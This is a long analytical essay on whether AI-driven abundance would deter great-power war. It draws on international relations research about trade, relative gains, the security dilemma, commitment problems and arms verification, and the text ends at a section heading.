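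Even if rich states have less to gain from war, they may lose fewer lives in it. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) discusses the possibility that prosperous countries can reduce battlefield deaths, "if only for themselves". A government that can fight with machines has less to fear from its own voters when it starts a war.

### Does fast growth help?

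A high income and a fast rise in income can have opposite effects on whether states fight. Growth gives people something to lose, but it also gives governments more money for weapons and more confidence in using them.

Charles Boehmer's *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (2010) found that between 1875 and 1999, faster-growing states were, if anything, more likely to take part in deadly disputes. Boehmer argued that growth emboldens governments, especially when another state provokes them. In 1938, the economist Alec Macfie had similarly noticed that wars between 1850 and 1914 tended to begin when trade was recovering from a slump, not when it was at its worst.

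Growth clearly doesn't have one reliable effect on governments. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, during the Depression, and economic misery helped bring Hitler to power. China hasn't fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, just as its long boom was starting, but it has used its new wealth to build a much stronger navy and press its claims in the South China Sea.

The evidence that higher incomes reduce conflict is much stronger for civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found that countries with $1,000 less income per person had 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall to isolate the effect of growth in African countries. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict the following year rose by half.

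The study is unusually convincing because it uses rainfall, which war doesn't affect, to separate the economy's effect on war from war's effect on the economy. But the result doesn't carry over easily to wars between states. Rebel groups have to recruit people who could earn a living elsewhere, so better wages make rebellion harder. By contrast, a government pays its soldiers out of taxes and can conscript more if needed, so a richer economy makes its army stronger.

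Even within countries, the type of income matters. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that in Colombia, violence rose in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, but rose in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose. Coffee pays the wages of many workers, whereas oil money is easier for armed groups to steal. *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy* (Rohner and Thoenig, 2021) reviews the wider research on poverty, development and civil war. As its title suggests, growth may not bring peace automatically. AI wealth that went mainly to the owners of data centres might resemble oil income more than coffee income.

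### Trade, and the expectation of trade

Studies of trade give mixed results. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found fewer disputes between states that depended more on trade with each other. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that heavy interdependence made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. The results could differ partly because the studies covered different periods and measured dependence differently.

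In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig separated trade between two countries from their trade with everyone else. More trade with each other made two countries less likely to fight, but more trade with the rest of the world made them more likely to, because each could replace the other's goods with imports from elsewhere. Abundance could also make fighting more likely, because a state whose AI systems and robots could make almost anything at home would lose little by cutting off a rival.

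Trade also makes states vulnerable. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) cites Kenneth Waltz's view that interdependence can produce conflict by making states feel economically exposed, and Stephen Van Evera's argument that Germany and Japan fought the Second World War partly to capture resource-rich territory.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, offers a way to reconcile these findings. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that the effect of trade on war depends on a state's expectations. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it is confident that the trade will continue, but if it expects to be shut out, it may fight to secure what it needs before it grows weaker.

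Suppose, for illustration, that continued trade is worth 100 to a state, and that losing it would cost the state 50 because its industries rely on imports. If the state is 90 per cent sure the trade will continue, its expected value is 85. If it is only 20 per cent sure, the expected value is −20. If the gain and the loss both grow tenfold, these values become 850 and −200. Higher stakes therefore make a state more contented if it is confident that trade will continue, but more desperate if it fears losing it.

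Japan in 1941 is the standard example of the frightened state. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that July and in effect stopped the sales. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. But the causation ran both ways, since the United States froze the assets after Japanese troops had moved into southern Indochina.

Copeland's account of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1970s is probably the closest historical match to Drexler's claim. The two countries traded very little, but Soviet leaders wanted Western technology and credit, and Copeland argues that the prospect of getting them encouraged more cooperative behaviour. Then Congress made normal trade depend on the Soviet Union letting more people emigrate, and in January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement. Relations worsened over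 the next few years.

This supports the idea that expected gains can influence a hostile great power. But both sides also had nuclear weapons and good reasons to limit their cost, and the Soviet Union was worried about China. Copeland's theory also applies only if the gains are believable. Forecasts of how rich advanced chips could make the world won't calm a rival that expects export controls to keep it from getting them.

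### Europe in 1914

Europe in 1914 is the usual counterexample to the claim that prosperity prevents war. Income per person in western Europe had risen by about three-quarters since 1870. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and banks and insurers did business across all the borders that armies soon crossed. The war killed millions and destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires, so the rulers who chose to fight lost far more than they could have gained.

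The historian Niall Ferguson has shown that European bond markets hardly reacted to the 1914 crisis until the last days of July, which suggests that lenders with a lot of money at stake expected peace. This is also a reason not to treat calm markets as evidence that governments will be sensible.

Researchers disagree about whether the outbreak of war in 1914 shows that trade fails to keep peace. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the war was not a failure of interdependence, because it began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were less integrated into the European economy than Britain, France and Germany were. The western powers had settled earlier crises over Morocco without fighting, but alliances pulled them into the eastern conflict. If this is right, a few economically integrated states can't rely on their own prosperity to keep them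 safe if they have promised to defend others.

Copeland puts more weight on German fears about the future. German leaders worried about losing access to markets and raw materials, and they were alarmed by Russia's rapid growth. Russia's railways and army were improving so fast that German generals thought they would be unable to win a war a few years later. In this account growth helped to cause the war, because it was happening to somebody else. (The reasoning is that of preventive war, which needs no quarrel over wealth.)

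However, Germany's leaders in 1914 could expect growth of only 2 or 3 per cent a year if they stayed at peace, and many of them thought they could have that after winning a war as well. The case shows that governments will risk a great deal of prosperity when they are afraid, but not what they would do if they expected peace to make them a thousand times richer.

### Western Europe after 1945

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and have not fought since. Western European income per person grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, reaching roughly two and a half times its 1950 level. European leaders tied their economies together during these years. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

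Shared abundance may have helped keep the peace in Western Europe after 1945, but almost everything else that might prevent a war arrived at around the same time. The Allies had occupied and disarmed Germany. The United States kept troops in Europe and founded NATO with its allies in 1949, before most of the growth had happened. Western European governments feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. Britain and later France acquired nuclear weapons, and West Germany became a democracy.

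Other western European cases help to separate these explanations a little. Spain and Portugal remained dictatorships until the 1970s without attacking their neighbours, so democracy can't be the only explanation. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO but nearly went to war over Cyprus in 1974, which suggests that a shared alliance isn't always enough. They were also poorer than most of the other members. Britain and Iceland, both prosperous democracies in the same alliance, never came near a real war, although their ships rammed each other during disputes over fishing.

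Prosperity didn't make these countries peaceful everywhere. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria, and in 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. They withdrew only after American financial pressure threatened the pound, which is some evidence that economic interests can stop a war.

The order of events matters for Drexler's argument. Western European states first had protection against each other, and shared growth then gave them reasons to keep the arrangement. Schuman's plan also gave France some control over the industries Germany would need to rearm. The comparable step for AI would be to put data centres or chip production under joint supervision early, rather than waiting for wealth to improve relations.

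### How far should this evidence move us?

It is hard to tell how far wealth makes countries peaceful, because peace also makes them rich. Trade poses a similar problem, because companies prefer to trade with countries that seem unlikely to become enemies. The rainfall method gets around the problem of separating wealth's effect from peace's for civil wars in farming countries, but nobody has found an equally good way to study great powers.

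The link between income and peace could also be partly due to a hidden cause, since rich states cluster together. Gibler, in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, found that the long-accepted link between equal strength and conflict disappeared, over the whole period from 1816 to 2001, once he accounted for the conditions in which states had first entered the international system. New states tend to appear in clusters, so neighbours often have both similar strength and unsettled borders.

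There are also very few relevant wars. In the data used by Caselli and colleagues, only 0.4 per cent of observations, or at most about 150, count as war, defined as sustained combat with at least 1,000 deaths in a year. A long war with several participants accounts for many of these observations. There have been almost no direct wars between great powers since 1945, and the exact number depends on how one counts China's fight with the United States in Korea.

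The scale of growth is the biggest difference between the historical record and Drexler's scenario. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, according to estimates from the Maddison Project. If utility is logarithmic, that gain is worth two-thirds as much as a thousandfold expansion, and it didn't prevent two world wars. But the growth took 200 years, so no government deciding whether to fight ever had the prospect of the whole gain. The record is therefore a poor test of whether the prospect of a sudden jump would bring peace, though it is a fair test of whether plenty does so gradually.

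The evidence should make an undecided reader slightly more confident that very rich states won't fight each other for farmland or ore, because the studies of territory agree reasonably well and the explanation makes sense. There is much less reason to expect restraint in contests over military power or political influence, where rich states have remained quite willing to use force. Copeland's cases suggest that expected gains matter, but they are few and disputed, so they justify at most a small shift towards Drexler's view.

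## Do states care more about being ahead than about being rich?

Rich states have continued to use force over power and influence, even when they had little interest in each other's land. One possible reason is that governments compare themselves with their rivals, so becoming twice as rich doesn't reassure them if a rival becomes four times as rich. International relations scholars call a state's gains compared with its rival's "relative gains". If states care mainly about these, Drexler's argument faces a serious problem, because two states can't both get ahead of each other, even if both become a thousand times richer.

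The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic case that they do in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no world government protects states from one another, so a state offered a profitable deal has to ask who will gain more from it. In a passage quoted by The Open University, Waltz wrote that even large gains for both sides won't persuade them to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". This comes close to denying the Paretotopian argument, but it applies only while the states fear each other.

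### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco developed Waltz's idea in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He described states as "defensive positionalists", which care less about getting as much as possible than about stopping others from gaining on them. He expressed a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought k is always above zero, even between allies.

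Suppose a deal creates 1,000 units, of which the weaker party gets 400 and the stronger gets 600. The weaker party's utility is 400 − 200k, so it refuses the deal only if k is above 2. If the split is 100 to 900, its utility is 100 − 800k, and it refuses if k is above 0.125. Multiplying the total by ten multiplies both the gain and the gap by ten, so these thresholds don't change. Such a state's decision therefore depends much more on the split than on the size of the gains.

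However, this depends on measuring the gap in units. Military strength may depend more on ratios, since a state with one and a half times its rival's resources can afford one and a half times as many tanks whether both are rich or poor. Suppose a state values each doubling of its own resources equally, as Drexler assumes, and judges the gap by the ratio between the two sides. Here is how large k would have to be for the weaker party to refuse, if both sides start with half a unit:

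| Split | Grieco's formula, any total | Ratio version, tenfold growth | Ratio version, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 33.9 |
| 60 to 40 | 2 | 5.1 | 16.5 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The ratio version is an illustration and does not come from Grieco. In the last two columns abundance does help, because the ratio stays the same while the state's own gain keeps growing. So even a state that cares a lot about its position might accept a smaller share of a much larger total. Nobody has measured k for a real government in either version.

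Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula also allows deals that Grieco's own description of it rules out. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down a deal if it thinks its partner will gain more. But if a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts.

Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will profit more from an alliance, yet still join if the alternative is certain destruction. The same applies to AI. A state with a k of 3 would rather nobody had the gains than take 40 per cent to its rival's 60. It should still sign if it expects its rival to go ahead anyway and take 90 per cent, but it should race if it thinks it has an even chance of taking the 90 per cent itself. Under Grieco's formula, a state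 in this position should in effect demand whatever share it expects to win by racing, however much it minds the gap.

### Does it matter how many rivals there are?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more. For example, a state might measure itself against the average of all the others. If a deal brings it 40 units and its partner 60, while a third state gets nothing, the others gain 30 on average. The state has moved ahead of that average, so it should accept the deal however large k is. With ten states, it could accept a deal that gave it 10 units and its partner 90 without falling behind the average.

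Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states were not in a prisoners' dilemma to begin with. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, read his work as showing that relative gains matter little when the possible absolute gains are substantial. That would support Drexler's argument, but it conflicts with Grieco's formula, in which the size of the gains drops out.

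Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' argument (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). Snidal answered with another proof of his result about the number of states. Mosher argues that such results still rest on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions (2003, *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*).

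For AI, the bigger difficulty is that governments compare themselves with particular rivals, not with an average. The United States worries far more about China than about Brazil, and Snidal himself allowed that relative gains can still matter when a few states dominate. If only two countries lead in AI, the two-state case is the relevant one.

### Wanting to be ahead, or wanting to be safe

A state might want to be ahead because it enjoys being first, or because it fears what a stronger rival could do to it. Waltz and Grieco both pointed to fear. The Open University quotes Grieco as writing that states are so sensitive to any loss of relative strength because of their interest in survival.

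Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which states' concern for relative gains comes entirely from their circumstances. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws the implication that scholars had been mistaking an effect for a cause. The danger in a state's surroundings explains how much it cares about relative gains.

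Suppose two states divide 1,000 units 600 to 400, and each state's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its resources. The richer state would have a 69 per cent chance of winning, so a war for all 1,000 units would be worth 692 units to it on average, before costs. If war costs it less than 92 units, it gains by attacking, and the poorer state was right to worry about the split. If war costs it 150 units, it does better by keeping its 600, and the poorer state can safely accept 400.

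Drexler's payoff matrix (95 for mutual cooperation, 100 for victory and −100 for defeat) shows why the motive matters so much. Here the state has a k of 1, meaning it cares as much about the gap between the two scores as about its own score. The table shows the minimum chance of success at which the state would make a bid for victory against a cooperative rival. As before, the two sides swap scores if the bid fails.

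| What the state cares about | If cooperation scores 95 | If cooperation scores 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own score | 97.5% | 75% |
| Its own score, and not being behind | 98.8% | 87.5% |
| Its own score, not being behind, and being ahead | 65.8% | 58.3% |

A state that only fears falling behind is more cautious than one that ignores its rival, because a failed bid would leave it far behind. Even so, if bids succeed 75 per cent of the time, it should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least slightly more likely than not to cooperate too. A state that also values being ahead will gamble at about a two-in-three chance of success, and raising the reward for cooperation from 50 to 95 makes little difference to it.

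Drexler's argument therefore fails for a government that strongly wants dominance for its own sake, because sharing would take away something that no amount of production can replace. The argument could still hold for a government that wants to be safe, but only if that government believes nobody could gain by attacking it. Drexler's hope that states could build defences that remove any gain from attacking matters more here than whether the economy grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

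Governments probably care about both being ahead and being rich. In the 1980s, Japan was an American ally that hosted American troops, and hardly anyone expected it to attack the United States. Yet in 1989 the Bush administration renegotiated a deal to develop the FS-X fighter aircraft with Japan, partly because critics feared that Japan would use American technology to build a competing aircraft industry. In an informal poll in 1990, Robert Reich, later the US labour secretary, asked groups of Americans whether they would prefer fast US growth with much faster growth in Japan, or slower growth in both countries. Most groups, though not the economists, preferred slower growth. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence about policy, but voters with these preferences would make an unequal deal harder for any president to defend.

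### When governments take the absolute gains

Governments have also let rivals gain more than they themselves did. The United States supported China's entry to the World Trade Organization in 2001, when China's economy was about an eighth the size of America's at market exchange rates. By 2021 it was about three-quarters the size. American leaders had expected China to grow quickly, and for years they judged that cheaper goods and a large new market were worth it. They became much less willing to accept China's faster growth as they came to see China as a military threat, which is what Powell's model would predict.

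The eradication of smallpox is a clearer example. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union supplied huge quantities of vaccine for the campaign, and the United States contributed money and experts. Neither side asked who would gain more, perhaps because neither could use the benefit against the other.

Keohane and Martin point out that Switzerland, Argentina and modern Britain are not trying to become the world's strongest military power. Between the world wars, the United States could reasonably have expected to become the strongest but didn't try to. John Mearsheimer, a realist they were criticising, conceded that relative gains may matter less when the threat of aggressive war is low, for example because each side has nuclear forces that could survive an attack.

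Military budgets also suggest that military superiority is not states' overriding aim. The United States spends roughly 3 per cent of its output on defence and China, by outside estimates, less than 2 per cent. Both could spend several times as much, but they spend most of their money on things such as pensions, health and education, which citizens value for their own sake.

### What governments say about AI

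American officials have talked about AI mostly as a contest. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as reasons. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

Chinese officials talk more about sharing. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. At a meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called AI a potential public good for all humanity, but he also urged China to catch up and become self-reliant in it. A government plan from 2017 also aims for world leadership in AI by 2030.

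These statements are weak evidence of motive. A White House that wants fewer rules for AI companies has good reason to describe AI development as a race, because rules look dangerous in a race. A country that is behind in advanced chips prefers sharing to dominance, but might change its mind if it took the lead.

Decisions that sacrifice wealth are better evidence of what states value. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The government then restricted chip sales that would have earned American companies billions of dollars. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying some American chips, even though Chinese alternatives are slower. In both cases a government gave up wealth for a better position or more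 independence.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. This looks like a choice of income over position, though American officials had defended earlier chip sales partly as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, health care and education, and to reach over 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. The plan extends to village clinics, which a government that cared only about its rank would have little reason to include.

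### Would a lead in AI last?

States have more reason to care about relative gains if a small lead could become permanent. The faster the growth, the larger the gap a short delay creates. Suppose two countries of equal size follow the same growth path, but one starts a year later. If output grows 3 per cent a year, the follower is always about 3 per cent poorer. If output doubles every year, as a thousandfold expansion within a decade would require, the follower always has half as much as the leader. Grieco's weaker party would refuse this 67 to 33 split if its k were above 1.

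Forethought argued in 2025 that AI might let one country outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, because a lead widens when growth keeps speeding up. Even steady growth could do this if other countries failed to match it. A country with a quarter of world output that grew by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, would produce half of it in about five years and nine-tenths in about 14. If the others also reached 30 per cent growth after two years, its share would level off at about 35 per cent. Whether an economic lead becomes dominance therefore depends heavily on how fast other countries can buy, copy or steal the technology.

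Total output isn't the same as military power, either. When Britain attacked China in 1839, China's economy was several times larger, but Britain had steamships and better guns. In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs. It still couldn't keep the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or testing its own bomb four years later.

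In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects AI to favour major powers over smaller ones, because armies will need huge drone forces directed by AI in large data centres. He thinks non-nuclear military power will depend on a country's drone factories, AI systems, battlefield data and ability to reorganise its armed forces. The United States leads in AI, but in his account it lacks a competitive drone industry and lost its 2026 war with Iran because its forces were obsolete. The Pentagon planned to increase production to 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026.

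Ferguson's essay argues for rearmament, and its judgement of the Iran war is his own. But if he is right about what military power requires, the leader in AI models won't automatically dominate. He sees China as the most obvious beneficiary because of its factories, though it has little battlefield data. So neither government has much reason to relax, since each can find an area where the other is ahead.

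## Would states still arm or strike first in a world of plenty?

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure, even if it only wants to be safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to guard its shipping, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary warned that if the German fleet ever became stronger than Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain.

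Jervis lists a larger reward for cooperating among the things that make cooperation more likely, and Drexler's abundance would provide it. But Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven most strongly by a state's fear of what will happen if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. Abundance would reduce this fear if it made countries harder to destroy, for example by giving them spare power stations and factories, but it would also let them build more weapons.

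How bad the dilemma gets depends largely on two things. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar spent on defence cancels more than a dollar spent on attack, states can feel safe without matching everything their rivals buy, and nobody gains by striking first. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it builds. Jervis combines the two into four possible worlds:

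| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | States alarm each other, but can usually find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may still pay | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, mainly because governments had misjudged the technology. They expected a quick war in which the first to attack would win, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the generals had known this, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

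### Promises that nobody can enforce

War also happens between states that understand each other well. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because fighting is destructive, under very broad conditions some settlement would leave both sides better off than a war. Rational governments can still fail to reach one for two reasons. The first is that each side hides its real strength and bluffs about what it will accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later have the power and the motive to break it.

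Suppose two equally strong states could share 1,000 units, and a war would destroy half of them. Fighting is worth 250 units to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than that. Now suppose one state will soon be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. Once that happens, the other could expect only 50 units from a war, and might have to settle for little more. It does better to fight now for an expected 250. The rising state would be willing to promise it 300, but no court could enforce that promise. If the total were ten times larger, all these amounts would be too, and the declining state would still fight.

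Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces three kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, it attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. States may also fight over something that would make its owner stronger in the next negotiation, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A dispute over advanced chip factories could be of this kind. When power shifts slowly, the rising state has time to compensate the declining state in instalments.

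Powell adds that the cost of staying armed can also lead to war. A state may decide that getting rid of a threat once is cheaper than guarding against it forever. Greater wealth doesn't obviously change that decision, because the rival can afford more weapons too, so each state may still have to spend the same share of its income on defence.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's reasons, and especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. AI could easily cause the sort of power shift Powell describes. A lead that took decades to build in steel or shipbuilding might take a year or two to build in AI.

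### When the size of the gains stops mattering

A state that fears betrayal may care more about surviving than about the size of its share, even if a war would destroy much of the wealth. Suppose again that each side holds 0.5 units today and that peace would bring it half of 1,000. With probability *q*, however, the rival will later betray it and leave it with 0.005 units, 1 per cent of what it has now. A war today would destroy half of the 1,000 units. The attacker would win with probability *w* and take 450 of the remaining 500 units. If it lost, it would keep 0.005.

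With logarithmic utility, a secure peace is better than ruin by ln(500/0.005) = 11.51, and victory is better than ruin by ln(450/0.005) = 11.41. So the state should attack if 11.41*w* > 11.51(1 − *q*), or *w* > 1.01(1 − *q*) approximately. This means it should attack roughly when it is more likely to win a war than its rival is to keep the peace.

The size of the gains again makes little difference. If the state sees a 30 per cent chance of betrayal, it needs a 71.5 per cent chance of victory when the total grows by half, 70.6 per cent when it grows a thousandfold, and 70.4 per cent when it grows a millionfold.

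Most of the deterrent effect of destruction vanishes as well. This table gives the chance of victory at which an attack breaks even in the thousandfold case, if the winner takes 90 per cent of whatever survives:

| Chance that the rival later betrays you | War destroys nothing | War destroys half | War destroys 90% | War destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 91% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
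| 30% | 67% | 71% | 82% | Never worth it |
| 50% | 48% | 50% | 59% | 77% |

Losing half the new wealth raises the break-even chance by only a few points. Destruction becomes a strong deterrent when it is nearly total. Even in the last column, the winner would end up with 18 times as much as it has today.

These figures assume that a betrayal would be as ruinous as a lost war. If good defences instead guaranteed the state at least 1 per cent of the enlarged total, or 10 units, even after a betrayal, and betrayal were as likely as not, the break-even chance of victory would rise from 50 per cent to 84. If the total grew by only half, protecting the same 1 per cent would raise it only to 62. So abundance does discourage attacks, provided that something stops a betrayal from being ruinous. Treaties and guarantees might help, but Drexler relies mainly on defences.

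### Drexler's reply

Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't provide security, and he argues separately for how states could become secure. He starts from uncertainty, which he thinks makes any bid for dominance a gamble. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he adds that using AI to do AI research makes surprises more likely, and that a government can't know what its rival has stolen. In 2023 the United States discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside its critical infrastructure for years. New weapons also behave unpredictably in battle, as tanks, radar and small drones did.

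He doesn't think clearing up the uncertainty would be safe, either. A state that became sure it was losing might do something desperate. One of his examples is a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could wreck unprotected data centres for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone.

Historical examples support the idea that strength is a poor guide to victory. Mateusz, writing in 2025 about work done at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. But uncertainty affects both sides of the inequality above. A government that knew nothing might give itself an even chance of winning and its rival an even chance of keeping the peace, which would leave it almost indifferent between war and peace. Drexler's argument works only if governments are less sure that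 they would win a war than that their rivals would keep the peace. Mateusz also notes that a state that expects to win the race might still attack to remove the remaining chance of losing.

Drexler also argues that states could escape this situation by using advanced AI to design new defensive systems and manufacture them in enormous numbers. He expects this to produce defensive stability, and in *Coercive Cooperation* he claims that it would move the world from Jervis's most dangerous category to his most stable one.

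States would also have to convince each other that the new weapons were defensive. Drexler proposes doing this through structured transparency, in which agreed checks reveal particular facts about a weapon and keep the rest secret. For example, inspectors might confirm that an interceptor can't fly more than 50 kilometres without learning how it finds its target. Each side would then rely on knowing what the other's forces can do, and would need much less faith in its intentions.

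States could keep competing at first while cooperating on verification methods and safety standards, which are useful whatever happens later. They could then switch to defensive weapons once the risks and opportunities became obvious. Drexler calls this approach the late pivot.

### Could defence win?

Complete protection from nuclear weapons looks unlikely, but states may not need it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) published by RAND and Perry World House, Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system probably couldn't make a disarming first strike reliable. The system would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. A perfect missile shield is even less likely, and an enemy could get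 round one by smuggling bombs into the country.

This helps Drexler more than it hurts him. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth wouldn't let one nuclear state conquer another. That is good reason to believe defensive stability can survive very unequal wealth, at least for countries with nuclear weapons. Countries without them might therefore try to acquire them.

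But the stability comes from both sides being vulnerable. If neither can protect its cities, neither can attack without being destroyed, and Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for defence. Protecting cities then becomes an offensive act, because a state with a working shield could attack without fear of retaliation. Drexler's mass deployment of defences would therefore have to protect both sides at the same pace. Even an imperfect shield can lead a rival to build new weapons. Fearon thinks American missile defence helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to get round it.

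States with nuclear weapons would also still have plenty to fight over. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more about the outcome may win, so disputes over places such as Taiwan would remain dangerous. In conventional war, he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI will make them easier to spot and hit.

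Cyber conflict is harder to predict. A defender has to close every hole in its software, while an intruder needs to find only one, and AI can search for holes on behalf of either. Drexler expects defenders to benefit because AI is improving quickly at both coding and mathematical proof, which could help engineers prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Engineers have already done this on a small scale for the core of the seL4 operating system, which has about 9,000 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years to build and prove. AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and it won't stop somebody from bribing an engineer or tampering with a chip. Power grids and water systems would also stay exposed until their owners replaced a lot of old equipment.

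Fearon is unsure which side would have the advantage if both had equally good AI. He suggests that suspecting they had been hacked might make everyone a little more cautious, since a general who can't trust his own communications has less reason to start a war. But if only one side could clear intruders from its own systems and disable the other's, it would have a large advantage in the opening weeks.

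Defence is hardest in biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself, while a vaccine has to be designed, tested, made and given to people one at a time. Drexler's answer is prevention. He imagines AI systems that monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in before anyone makes a dangerous organism, and he admits that this "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". Whoever ran such a system would have a great deal of power over every laboratory on Earth, so states would have reason to fear a rival running it.

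States have some reason to avoid biological weapons, since a plague could easily spread to their own people. Fearon worries more about terrorists, small groups and laboratory accidents. He thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in controlling those dangers, as the Americans and Soviets did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But legitimate research would be very hard to separate from dangerous research.

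### Can anyone check what software can do?

AI is harder to inspect than missile silos because the same model may plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look deep inside a country's companies and armed forces to check compliance. That access would expose the secrets the government was trying to protect.

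Vaynman and Volpe would try to make military uses of AI recognisable rather than control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards such as separate hardware or watermarks for military systems, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The idea is ingenious, but it would mainly identify the military systems of those who follow the rules. A state planning a surprise attack would have strong reason to run its military software on civilian machines.

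Drexler avoids part of the problem because he wants to verify weapons more than AI models. A gun fixed in concrete can't be used to invade another country, whatever software aims it. Drones are harder to restrict to defence, since a software update or a bigger battery could turn patrol drones into a strike force. Even defensive equipment can support an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without good air defences to cover its troops. He also notes that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected Germany's western fortifications to make it harder for France to help the countries of central Europe.

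An even bigger difficulty may be that the productive power that is supposed to create abundance and defences would also let states build weapons quickly. In Jervis's stable world, peaceful states get a warning because an aggressor usually needs a long time to build an attacking force. Faster production would shorten that warning. If the force takes two years to build, inspections every six months will detect it well before it is finished. If automated factories can build it in three months, the entire force could be built between inspections.

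### The years before the defences are ready

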